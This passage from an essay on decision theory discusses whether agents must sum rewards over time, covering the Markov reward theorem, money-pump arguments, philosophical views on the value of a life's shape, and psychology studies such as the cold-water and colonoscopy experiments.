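Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with a coin toss that gives chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer that the toss give an apple on heads rather than a banana, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better.

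Continuity lets us assign each history a numerical utility. The best history has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any other history is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that history and a gamble with chance $p$ of the best and $1-p$ of the worst. Only the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

The axioms do not involve time. They treat each history as a single outcome, so two histories that differ only in their last step may have unrelated utilities. An agent may therefore need to remember its entire past to choose well.

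### A fifth axiom

Debreu's theorem doesn't apply to the steps inside the package, because it assumes that we can combine the entries of a list freely. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the steps of a history can't be combined this way. For example, a can-collecting robot that has just run its battery flat can't begin its next step at full charge. The axioms therefore have to be about what happens when a possible step comes before a possible continuation.

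Bowling and colleagues use the fact that gambles can reveal how much better one thing is than another. If the agent finds an even chance of $A$ or $D$ exactly as good as an even chance of $B$ or $C$, then $u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C)$, so $A$ beats $B$ by as much as $C$ beats $D$. Gambles with uneven chances can be used to say that the first gap is some multiple of the second.

Now let $t$ be a single step, and write $t \cdot A$ for the gamble $A$ with $t$ placed in front of every history. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that each step $t$ has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 with the following property. If $q = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$, then for all $A$ and $B$

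$$q\,(t \cdot A) + (1-q)\,B \;\sim\; q\,(t \cdot B) + (1-q)\,A.$$

Putting $t$ first multiplies the gap between $A$ and $B$ by γ(t), the same factor for every pair. Suppose γ(t) = 1, and let $A$ be a holiday, $B$ a week at work and $t$ a day of rain. One coin toss leads either to rain and then the holiday, or to work with no rain. Another leads either to rain and then work, or to the holiday with no rain. Both tosses have the same chance of rain, of the holiday and of work. They differ only in whether the rain comes before the holiday or before work, and the agent must be indifferent between them.

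The formula for utility follows in a few lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history that consists of $t$ alone. Put any history $h$ in place of $A$ and the empty history in place of $B$. Since the two gambles are equally good, their expected utilities are equal:

$$q\,u(t \cdot h) + 0 = q\,r(t) + (1-q)\,u(h).$$

Since $(1-q)/q = \gamma(t)$, dividing by $q$ gives

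$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

$$u = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

The reward $r(t)$ depends only on the step $t$, so it is a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They call this the Markov reward theorem and have formalised it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They also give a procedure for finding $r(t)$ and $\gamma(t)$. If a step has utility 10 on its own and 19 when it happens twice in a row, then $\gamma(t) = 19/10 - 1 = 0.9$.

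This sum is more general than the textbook return because the discount can change from step to step. When γ(t) = 0, nothing after $t$ counts, as at the end of a game. Some unexpected rules fit this form, including Ren and Xie's all-success rule. Subtracting 1 from the rule's values of 1 and 0 gives the empty history utility 0. If a success has reward 0 and γ = 1, and a failure has reward −1 and γ = 0, then an unbroken run of successes totals 0 and any other run totals −1. So an agent that cares only about unbroken success satisfies all five axioms.

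### A multiplier on the future

Pitis had reached almost the same equation in 2019, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the route to it. Their extra axiom is memorylessness: $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when $t \cdot A$ is at least as good as $t \cdot B$. An agent that satisfies it can ignore the past when it compares futures. The utilities $u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot A)$ then rank all gambles in the same way, and two utilities that do this can differ only in their zero and their unit. So

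$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h),$$

where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number, including one above 1.

To get the plain sum, they need a stronger axiom, additivity. Take two gambles that have the same opening steps in branches of equal probability. Replacing those opening steps with others, in both gambles at once, must not change which gamble is better, even if the remaining branches differ. To see the effect, start from the trivial fact that an even chance of $h$ or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or $h$. Additivity allows us to put $t$ in front of the first item on each side:

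$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot h) + \tfrac12\,(\text{nothing}) \;\sim\; \tfrac12\,t + \tfrac12\,h.$$

Hence $r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, and $m(t) = 1$ whenever $u(h)$ is not zero.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of step $t$ followed by $h$ |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, with $m(t)$ above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
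| The same, with one γ for all steps | $r(t) + \gamma\,u(h)$ |
| Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ |

Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be 0 or any positive number, but strictly, the equivalence requires γ(t) to be above 0. Under the all-success rule, for example, γ(t) is 0 for a failure. Every future after the failure is then equally bad, although the agent would have ranked those futures differently before it.

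The difference between memorylessness and additivity can change which option an agent prefers. Suppose the first half of a journey is either pleasant, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.1 (perhaps because it leaves the traveller exhausted), or dull, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. The multiplier scales the value of the second half, which is either 10 or 5. The pleasant start followed by the better ending has a utility of 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the dull start followed by the worse ending has a utility of 1 + 1 × 5 = 6. The journey with the better option in each half has the lower utility, which could never happen with a plain sum.

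Two earlier rules also fit the formula with multipliers. The first is the product of positive rewards, minus 1, where a reward of $r$ contributes $r - 1$ and multiplies the value of later steps by $r$. For (6, 6) this gives 5 + 6 × 5 = 35, which is 36 − 1. The second is the exponential utility of a cautious agent. With a risk coefficient of −0.001, gaining 100 dollars contributes 95.2 and multiplies the value of later steps by 0.905, while losing 100 dollars multiplies it by 1.105. Such an agent satisfies all five axioms as long as it never faces a loss, and it still satisfies memorylessness when it does.

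Economists had argued that the multiplier can't exceed 1. Epstein (1983) extended stationarity to choices between gambles, and Pitis explains that Epstein and Richard Meyer reached this limit by assuming that utility is bounded and that the agent can evaluate any sequence of steps, including one step repeated forever. If a step has a multiplier of 1.1, its reward must be 0, or repeating it forever would have no finite utility. But then putting fifty copies of the step in front of a history worth 1 raises the utility to 117, and adding more copies raises it past any bound. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. A chess player never has to evaluate a game in which White moves the same pawn to the same square on every turn. He therefore allows multipliers above 1 as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

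Pitis states his own axioms for pairs of a state and a policy, because a history alone omits what might have happened. A history in which the agent risked a disaster and avoided it looks the same as one with no such risk. He adds three axioms to the four standard ones: policies that produce identical behaviour are equally good, plans made before an action agree with preferences after it, and the effect of what happens after step $n$ fades as $n$ grows. Preferences based on the textbook return satisfy all seven, but so do some preferences that it cannot represent. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to seven routes. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit five of them put the other two in the wrong order, and he proves that the same happens for every fixed γ below 1.

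A fixed discount can still produce the right behaviour. If $U^*(s,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $U^*(s')$ is the utility of acting optimally from the next state, then Pitis sets the reward to

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')].$$

The discounted sum of these rewards has the same optimal policy as the original preferences, for any γ below 1. Its ranking of the other policies may be wrong, so an agent that never finds the optimal policy could choose a worse policy over a better one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention an even simpler method, which gives a reward of +1 for each action that matches the desired policy and −1 for any other. It works for every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but the designer must already know the policy.

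### Testing the maximum

Suppose the utility of a history is its largest reward, counting from zero, and the agent has just received a reward of 5. If one possible future peaks at 10 and another at 0, their utilities differ by 10. Including the opening 5 gives histories with maxima of 10 and 5, which differ by 5, so γ must be 0.5. If the futures instead peak at 4 and 0, their utilities differ by 4, but both histories have a maximum of 5 once the opening reward is included, so γ must be 0. This utility therefore violates the fifth axiom, which requires the same γ for both pairs because they follow the same step.

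Rescaling the maximum doesn't help. If the agent distinguishes peaks of 4 and 0 at all, γ must be 0 after a reward of 5. The agent then could not distinguish any later peaks, even those above 5.

The failure appears in ordinary choices, such as one between a future whose highest reward is certain to be 6 and a coin toss between futures that peak at 10 and 0. If the agent has received nothing yet, it takes the sure 6, because the toss has an expected maximum of 5. If it has already received a reward of 5, the toss leads to a maximum of 10 or 5, which averages 7.5, so it gambles. Like Megiddo's gambler, it changes its mind because of what it has already won.

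An agent that ranks gambles by their expected maximum reward satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Every history has a number, so the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness) and never ranks them in a circle (transitivity). Independence holds because mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, adds the same amount to both expected values. Continuity holds because, for example, a 60% chance of a peak of 10 and a 40% chance of 0 is exactly as good as a certain 6. The agent violates only the axiom about time, and it would satisfy that one too if each step came with a record of the best reward so far.

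Other goals violate the same axiom. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who wants an agent to take different actions in two situations but doesn't mind which action comes first. The designer prefers action 2 in the second situation if the agent took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. A multiplier can shrink the gap in value between two futures but can't reverse which one is preferred, so no Markov reward on those situations expresses the goal.

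### How later authors read the theorem

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the five axioms as restrictions that a designer accepts by writing down a Markov reward. Completeness concerns them most, because philosophers have argued that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. Abel and colleagues wonder what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. A designer who gives each experience a single number has to assume that such a scale exists. They recommend continuing to use rewards while knowing what this gives up and being open to other ways of describing goals.

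They also write that independence excludes goals that are sensitive to risk, which is true of only some such goals. Suppose an agent scores each option by its average reward minus three times the variance. It prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. If each is mixed with an even chance of 0, the first becomes a toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second still scores 0. The agent now prefers the second, which violates independence. But the agent with exponential utility is also cautious, and it satisfies the axiom.

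Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own, just as a string of letters has none without a language. It acquires meaning when we decide how to combine rewards across time and possible outcomes, and how the combined values correspond to preferences. On this view, the discounted sum is one of many ways to express goals. They list others that can express goals Markov rewards cannot, including lexicographic orders and formulas of temporal logic, which describe what must happen and in what order.

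Abel and Ho point out that the proof of the Markov reward theorem relies on the standard objective of expected, discounted, accumulated reward, with a discount that may vary by experience. The theorem therefore identifies exactly which preferences that objective can express. They also suggest that researchers arguably chose such rules for combining rewards to make values easy to compute.

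## Does rationality require those assumptions?

An agent that judges sequences by their largest reward violates the axiom about time, but it may not want to satisfy that axiom. To show that the agent is irrational, we need an argument that starts from something it does want. The best-known attempt is the money pump, which starts from the premise that nearly every agent wants to avoid paying for what it could have for free.

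### What a money pump can establish

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a job candidate who prefers contract A to contract B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each swap. The candidate pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

A candidate who foresees this can stop after the first swap, so Gustafsson builds a version in which foresight doesn't prevent the loss. The candidate again starts with A. The dean offers A for a small fee, then B, then C, and leaves as soon as the candidate accepts an offer. A candidate who refuses all three keeps A for free. At the last offer, the candidate would take C, because they prefer C to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and since the candidate prefers B to C, they would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. The candidate prefers A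 to B by more than the small fee, so they accept the first offer and pay the fee.

Gustafsson finds money pumps against any agent that violates completeness, transitivity or independence, but his argument for continuity is weaker. An agent that refuses any risk of death, however small, for a better meal will pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. This isn't a full money pump, because the agent gets a reduction in risk for its money.

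These arguments constrain how an agent ranks gambles over final outcomes. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". If an agent cares how good its best moment was, or whether things got better over time, that belongs in the outcome. The arguments don't require the value of an outcome to be the sum of the values of its moments.

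We can check this with the agent that maximizes its expected largest reward. Offered a choice between a sure 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0, it takes the 6 if it has earned nothing so far, but gambles if it has already earned 5. Suppose a fair coin decides whether its first reward is 5 or 0. Its best plan is to gamble after a 5 and take the 6 after a 0, which gives an expected maximum of 6.75, compared with 6 for always taking the 6 and 6.25 for always gambling. The agent still prefers this plan after the first reward arrives, so nobody can charge it a fee to switch plans.

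The agent would be making a mistake if it planned by the peak of the whole history but ignored the 5 when the time came to choose. It would then take the sure 6, although gambling after a 5 gives an expected peak of 7.5. An agent that knew it would do this would give up something to commit itself to the gamble in advance.

Putting the past into the outcome could be cheating, and Gustafsson worries about a related trick. The candidate could insist that A after three swaps is a different thing from A at the start, and with enough distinctions of this kind any series of choices looks rational. His rule is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. That seems sensible, but it means we can't set up the money pump until we know whether an agent may care about its past.

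Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility theory, which is about choices between gambles. They also argue that engineers can build useful AI tools whose preferences are only locally coherent. But even someone who accepts all of expected utility theory needs a further argument for separability across time.

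### The past is fixed

One such argument is that nobody can change the past, so it should have no bearing on what to do now. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that gives the idea some appeal. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because that seems little next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that he certainly wouldn't spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car, and realises he has made an error.

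An agent can't choose between pasts, so all its options share the same past rewards. Whether it can ignore those rewards depends on how it combines them with future ones. Past rewards cancel out if the agent compares sums, but they can change which option is best if it compares maxima, as the previous section showed. Arguing that the past doesn't matter because it is fixed therefore assumes separability, which the argument was meant to support.

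Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an everyday counterexample. Someone likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. Having drunk wine last night is a good reason for them to skip it tonight, even though last night can't be changed. Savage's car buyer made a mistake by his own standards, because the price of the car had nothing to do with what he wanted from a radio. The wine drinker, however, does care about what happened yesterday, and reflecting that the past is fixed need not change that.

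### Keeping to a plan

Peter Hammond, an economist, has a more ambitious argument. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992), he represents a problem as a tree, with points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and a consequence at the end of each path. He asks for a rule of behaviour that covers every finite tree and meets two conditions:

- Consistency: what the agent should do at some point is the same whether we look at the whole tree or only at the part that remains.
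- Consequentialism: only the available consequences matter, and the layout of the tree does not.

Hammond proves that the agent must then have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that satisfies independence.

An agent that violates independence risks giving up reward needlessly. One example is the agent from the previous section that scores a gamble by its average minus three times its variance. Suppose it faces a fair coin toss that gives it 0 on tails and a choice between 1 and 0 on heads. Before the toss, planning to take the 1 gives it an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores −0.25, while planning to refuse gives it 0 for certain, which scores 0. So it plans to refuse. But once the coin has come up heads, the 1 is certain and scores 1, so the agent takes it. If it foresees this, it will give up 0.1 in advance to have the offer withdrawn, since a certain −0.1 beats −0.25. It could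 have had 0 without giving up anything by sticking to its plan.

The agent can avoid this problem in two ways. Mark Machina, another economist, proposed one in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* explains his idea: the agent's later preferences should take account of any risk it has already borne, so that they always agree with its earlier ones. After heads, our agent still treats the 1 as half of an even gamble, and turns it down as planned. Machina objects that Hammond's consequentialism is "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject", an objection that *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes and finds compelling.

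The philosopher Edward McClennen defended the other option, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent carries out its plan because it adopted the plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. Gustafsson rejects this option. Hammond would accommodate it by including the resolution, and whether the agent kept it, in the history that the agent cares about.

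Both replies are consistent, but under either one the agent refuses a free reward of 1 because of a tails result that didn't happen. That is hard to defend, and I think it strengthens Hammond's case for independence.

None of this requires separability across time, however. Hammond labels each ending with the "history of ethically relevant consequences" along the path that leads there. When he cuts off the part of the tree that lies in the past, the endings keep their labels, so a reward received before the cut still counts. He also notes that his conditions imply no restrictions beyond the ranking and independence. An agent that maximises its expected largest reward satisfies both. To derive separability across time, Hammond would have to add the premise that a consequence contains only what is still to come.

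People do abandon plans for reasons to do with time, but usually because of how they weigh delay. In an example from Schwarz's textbook, someone prefers 10 units of pleasure today to 11 tomorrow, yet prefers 11 in five days to 10 in four. Four days later, the choice is again between 10 today and 11 tomorrow, and they take the 10. This person may well be adding. Suppose that pleasure has a weight of 1 today, 0.8 tomorrow, 0.55 in four days and 0.52 in five. The first comparison is then 10 against 8.8, and the second is 5.5 against 5.72. So an agent can always sum its rewards and still keep breaking its plans. The wine drinker doesn't sum, but on Tuesday still wants to skip the glass they planned on Monday to skip.

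### Equal concern for every moment

The remaining argument is based on fairness between the parts of a life. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that nobody should prefer a lesser good now to a greater one later. If every moment matters equally, perhaps we should add up the good in each.

Sidgwick's principle rules out discounting, so it is an awkward defence of the standard formula, which discounts. It also doesn't single out the plain sum, because the maximum and the minimum ignore timing just as completely. Schwarz's textbook lists several streams of pleasure over nine days, including one that rises from 1 to 9, one that falls from 9 to 1, and one that stays at 5. Each totals 45, so the plain sum ranks them equally. The maximum also ranks the rising and falling streams equally, at 9 each, and so does the minimum, at 1 each. But the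 maximum ranks the steady stream last of the three, while the minimum ranks it first.

A better version of the argument is adapted from a proof about populations that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, with moments in place of people. Its three assumptions are that the agent maximises expected utility, that the order of moments doesn't matter, and that two gambles are equally good if they give each moment the same expected well-being. A fair coin toss between the lives (20, 0) and (0, 20) gives each moment an expected well-being of 10, so the toss is as good as (10, 10). The two lives are equally good because they differ only in order, so the toss is also as good as either of them. Therefore (20, 0) is exactly as good as (10, 10). The same reasoning works for other numbers, so only the total matters.

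Someone who prefers an even life will object to the assumption about expected well-being at each moment, because the toss produces an uneven life whichever way it lands. Schwarz argues that if we favour even distributions between people and also accept expected utility, we should give up the corresponding assumption about people. Hammond accepts that assumption because he thinks it doesn't matter to one person how their luck correlates with someone else's. His reason doesn't carry over to moments, because the same person lives through both days and may care a great deal whether a bad one comes with a good one.

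### Lives of different lengths

The case against the sum is clearest when a choice affects how many moments there will be. *Aggregating utility across time* (Schwarz, 2024) compares a long life of eleven stages, each worth 1, with a short life of a single stage worth 10. The long life has the higher sum, 11 to 10. If 2 is subtracted from every stage, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8. Subtracting any amount above 0.1 reverses the ranking.

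This matters because the zero of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is arbitrary. If all lives had eleven stages, subtracting 2 from each stage would lower every total by 22 and leave their ranking unchanged. When lives differ in length, the choice of zero decides which is better. The same problem arises for the maze-running agent that gets −1 for each step until it escapes. If we add 2 to every reward, it gets +1 per step and does best by never leaving.

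A defender of the sum can answer this by giving the zero a meaning. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the empty history has a utility of 0, so a step has a positive reward exactly when that step alone is better than the empty history. Subtracting 2 then changes what the agent wants and is not a harmless change of scale. The philosopher John Broome does something similar for human lives in his book *Weighing Lives*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his account starts from a neutral level of well-being, at which an addition makes things neither better nor worse.

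Fixing the zero does not help with Schwarz's other example, a choice between a short happy life and a very long, barely tolerable one. Suppose a happy year is worth 10 and a barely tolerable one 0.1. Eighty happy years are worth 800, so by summing, more than 8,000 barely tolerable years are better. Giving a barely tolerable year a smaller positive value only increases the number of years needed. If we value it at zero instead, adding such years never improves a life, even for someone who is glad of each of them.

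Discounting would also block the conclusion. With γ = 0.99 per year, the eighty happy years are worth about 552, and the tolerable years can never add up to more than 10. But discounting makes everyone's later years count for less, which violates Sidgwick's principle.

Schwarz thinks it is surely not irrational to prefer the short and happy life, and I find it difficult to disagree. If even one person can rationally have this preference, then rationality doesn't require agents to sum their rewards over time, so his argument doesn't need everyone to share it.

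Averaging the stages looks like an easy repair. The short life then wins by 10 to 1, and subtracting 2 from everything leaves it ahead. But Schwarz shows that the average has faults of its own:

- It ranks a long life at −10 throughout above a single stage at −11, so it prefers any amount of misery to a brief spell that is slightly worse.
- Given a happy life of six stages at 10, it would sooner add one miserable stage at −5 than three decent stages at 3. The averages are about 7.9 and 7.7.

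Someone might have such preferences, he allows, but they are no general demand of rationality.

He also tries both rules on beliefs, where the score at each moment is how accurate the agent is. A fair coin will land tonight. On heads you die soon after waking, and on tails you live on for a long time. How confident of heads should you be when you wake? The sensible answer is 50%. Let $x$ be your confidence in heads, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth. If survival will quickly show you that the coin landed tails, your error on tails lasts for only one of your $n$ remaining belief states. The rule of lowest average inaccuracy then has you minimise

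$$(1-x)^2 + \frac{x^2}{n},$$

which gives $x = n/(n+1)$, or 99% for $n = 99$. The total has the opposite fault. Suppose that on tails you never learn the result and keep your waking belief for all $n$ states. Minimising $(1-x)^2 + n x^2$ gives $x = 1/(n+1)$, or 1%. Each rule recommends near-certainty about a fair coin because of how many later moments there will be. Schwarz thinks that for practical choices we can simply drop separability, but he doesn't see how to do that for beliefs.

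In his talk *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome raises a problem about valuing longer lives across a whole society. He begins from the thought that the world has improved in at least one respect over the last two centuries, because people live longer. Two towns might always have a thousand inhabitants each, all equally well off. In one, each person lives for eighty years, and in the other, each lives for forty and twice as many are born. At any moment the two towns look the same. If the value of a history depends only on how good each moment is, the longer lives make no difference to it. The example suggests that we can't value a society's moments without knowing whose moments they are, though it is no objection to adding up value within a single life, where every extra year goes to the same person. Broome points out that the question of how to value each time comes before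 the usual one about discounting, since there is nothing to discount until each time has a value.

### The shape of a life

Lives of equal length also raise a problem for summing. Velleman describes one life that begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. Another has the same levels of well-being in reverse, from a blissful childhood to a miserable old age. He thinks most people would call the first life better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, which is enough for his purposes because if well-being were additive, we could rule it out without considering how the lives unfold.

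That last step doesn't follow if "additive" only means separable, because a sum that gives more weight to later years also favours the uphill life. The philosopher Michael Slote, whose work Velleman builds on, suggested that the prime of life counts for more than childhood or old age, which also amounts to using a weighted sum.

A preference for improvement as such can turn out to be a weighted sum as well. Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, describes a view, which he finds in Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm, that a rise in well-being is itself good for a person and a fall is itself bad. Suppose that each change counts in proportion to its size, with weight $k$. The changes along the way cancel, and what remains is

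$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + k\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(r_{i+1}-r_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + k\,(r_n - r_1).$$

With $k = 0.5$, the life (1, 5, 9) is worth 19 and (9, 5, 1) is worth 11. We get the same values by giving the first stage a weight of 0.5 and the last a weight of 1.5. Separability would fail only if changes mattered in some less even way, for instance if falls hurt more than equal rises helped.

Fletcher holds that well-being at the end of a life contributes more than well-being at any other point. One of his reasons is that an uphill life still seems better than a downhill one when both end by accident in early adulthood, before a story could play out or a prime of life arrive. This too is a weighted sum if the length of the life is known. But an agent that doesn't know when it will stop can't set the weights in advance, because a moment loses its extra weight as soon as another one follows.

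Velleman gives examples that no weighting can handle. In one, a politician struggles for years and then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. In another, two people each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happiness, one because the marriage matures and the other because it ends and a second marriage goes well. We can suppose that the two lives in each pair are equally good at every moment. Velleman thinks they may still differ in value, since the bad years contributed to the later success or happiness in one life and were wasted in the other. If he is right, no rule that uses only the value of each moment is adequate, whether it takes the sum, the maximum or the minimum, because those values are the same in both lives.

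Velleman also objects to the idea that early years make a permanent contribution to a life's total. If a life lasts eighty years and each is worth between −1 and 1, the total after fifteen perfect years can still end up between −50 and 80, and after fifteen dreadful ones between −80 and 50. Velleman says that nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography and thinks that the subject is "fifteen years to the good". I am less sure about this objection. Later disasters can't take away a happy childhood, and it doesn't seem absurd to count it permanently in a person's favour.

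The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), discusses counting only the peak of a life. This answers half of Velleman's complaint, since a wretched start doesn't limit how good the life can be, although an early triumph still guarantees a minimum. It also ranks the short happy life higher wherever we put the zero. But it makes decades of agony after one glorious afternoon no worse than decades of contentment after the same afternoon, which few people would accept as advice about how to live, let alone as a requirement of reason.

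### Putting the past into the present

Philosophers who think that a life is worth the total of its moments have a good reply to most of this. They say that the comparison doesn't hold the moments equal. A person who succeeds after years of struggle feels relief and triumph, and remembers how bad things were. Someone whose life is getting worse has regrets. These feelings are part of how well the person is doing at the time, so counting them gives the uphill life a higher total. Fletcher credits Fred Feldman with a sophisticated explanation of this kind, and cites Ben Bradley among those who deny that the story connecting the events adds any value of its own.

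Schwarz's textbook describes the corresponding move for the wine drinker. If each day's entry records whether there was wine that day and whether there was any the day before, a sum can express the preference after all. The original list arguably left out something the drinker cared about.

Velleman answers that his examples already include the relief and the regret, and that people asked to explain their preference cite the trend, saying that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But it is hard to imagine two lives in such detail that every feeling balances. When we picture the politician's victory, we probably picture him enjoying it more than a lottery win, whatever Velleman stipulates. The examples are therefore weaker evidence against the sum than they first appear, though this doesn't make the preference irrational in someone who understands the stipulation and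 still holds it.

Another view, held by Dorsey (2015), is that later events can change the value of earlier ones. Fletcher reports his example of O. J. Simpson, who won the Heisman Trophy, the top award in American college football, and later fell into public disgrace. For Dorsey, the victory was worth less to Simpson even at the time, because of what it led to. The value of a life can then still be the sum of the values of its moments, but no one could have known the value of that moment on the day. Velleman finds it more natural to say that a happy adulthood makes up for a bad childhood without making the childhood any better.

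If a moment's value can depend on the entire past, the additive view rules nothing out, because a sum over moments can then reproduce any preference over histories, as the previous sections explained. A more principled version lets a moment's value depend on whatever is present in it, including memories and moods, but not on facts that have left no trace. Suppose a woman struggles for ten years and succeeds, and then an illness erases every memory of the struggle. On this version, her success can from then on be worth no more to her than an equally pleasant windfall. On Velleman's view, it still redeems the ten years. Someone who would choose her life over a life with the windfall, knowing that she will never remember why it was better, has an unusual preference, but that preference doesn't expose them to a money pump.

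## How do people judge sequences of experiences?

Philosophers test the idea of summing against imagined lives, while psychologists have put people through short episodes of pain or pleasure, recorded how each moment felt, and then asked for a judgement of the whole episode. People don't seem to add up the moments. They may be misjudging the total or they may care about something else, and the same choice can fit either explanation.

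### Cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about a degree. The extra 30 seconds were milder but still unpleasant. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

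Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. Nobody who wanted to minimise total pain would do that, so the number should be compared with zero rather than with the half expected from random choice. The students had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end, 17 chose the longer trial, as did five of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the running reports, 24 of 37 chose the longer trial.

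The researchers explain this with the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last. For the 21 students who felt relief, discomfort averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90, so the rule gives about 8.5 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one. In a related finding, called duration neglect, the length of an episode has little effect on how people judge it. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice.

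An earlier study by Varey and Kahneman used only numbers. Participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

| Rule | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Less unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 19 | The shorter series |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | The longer series |
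| Peak-end | 8 | 6 | The longer series |

The average and the peak-end rule make the same prediction here, as they do for the cold water. These results are good evidence that people don't go by the total, but they can't show which of the other two rules people follow.

### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients at a Toronto hospital who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, report that the average of peak and final pain correlated at 0.67 with patients' later ratings of the whole procedure. Duration correlated at 0.03 with those ratings, even though some procedures lasted many times longer than others.

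*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a later randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

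The effect on behaviour was less clear. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the patients with the extended procedure returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found.

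The trial is also weaker evidence against adding than it looks, because the group that remembered less pain had not clearly suffered more. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and average pain happened to be slightly lower in that group. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 for the extended procedure and 99 for the ordinary one, although the extra time must have added some pain for each patient.

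The same data raise a doubt about the peak-end rule. Patients' ratings correlated 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain and 0.33 with final pain. If peak and final pain were unrelated to each other, the best weighted combination of the two would correlate 0.55 with the ratings, no better than average pain. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's overall judgements. The average predicted those judgements about as well, while duration had almost no effect, so the evidence for duration neglect is stronger than the evidence for the peak-end rule.

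### Saving the best for last

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked people to choose between future experiences, whereas pain studies ask them to judge past ones. Of 95 Harvard students, 86% preferred a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant to one at a local Greek restaurant. Of this group, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they were offered both dinners and chose the order, 57% put the French dinner second.

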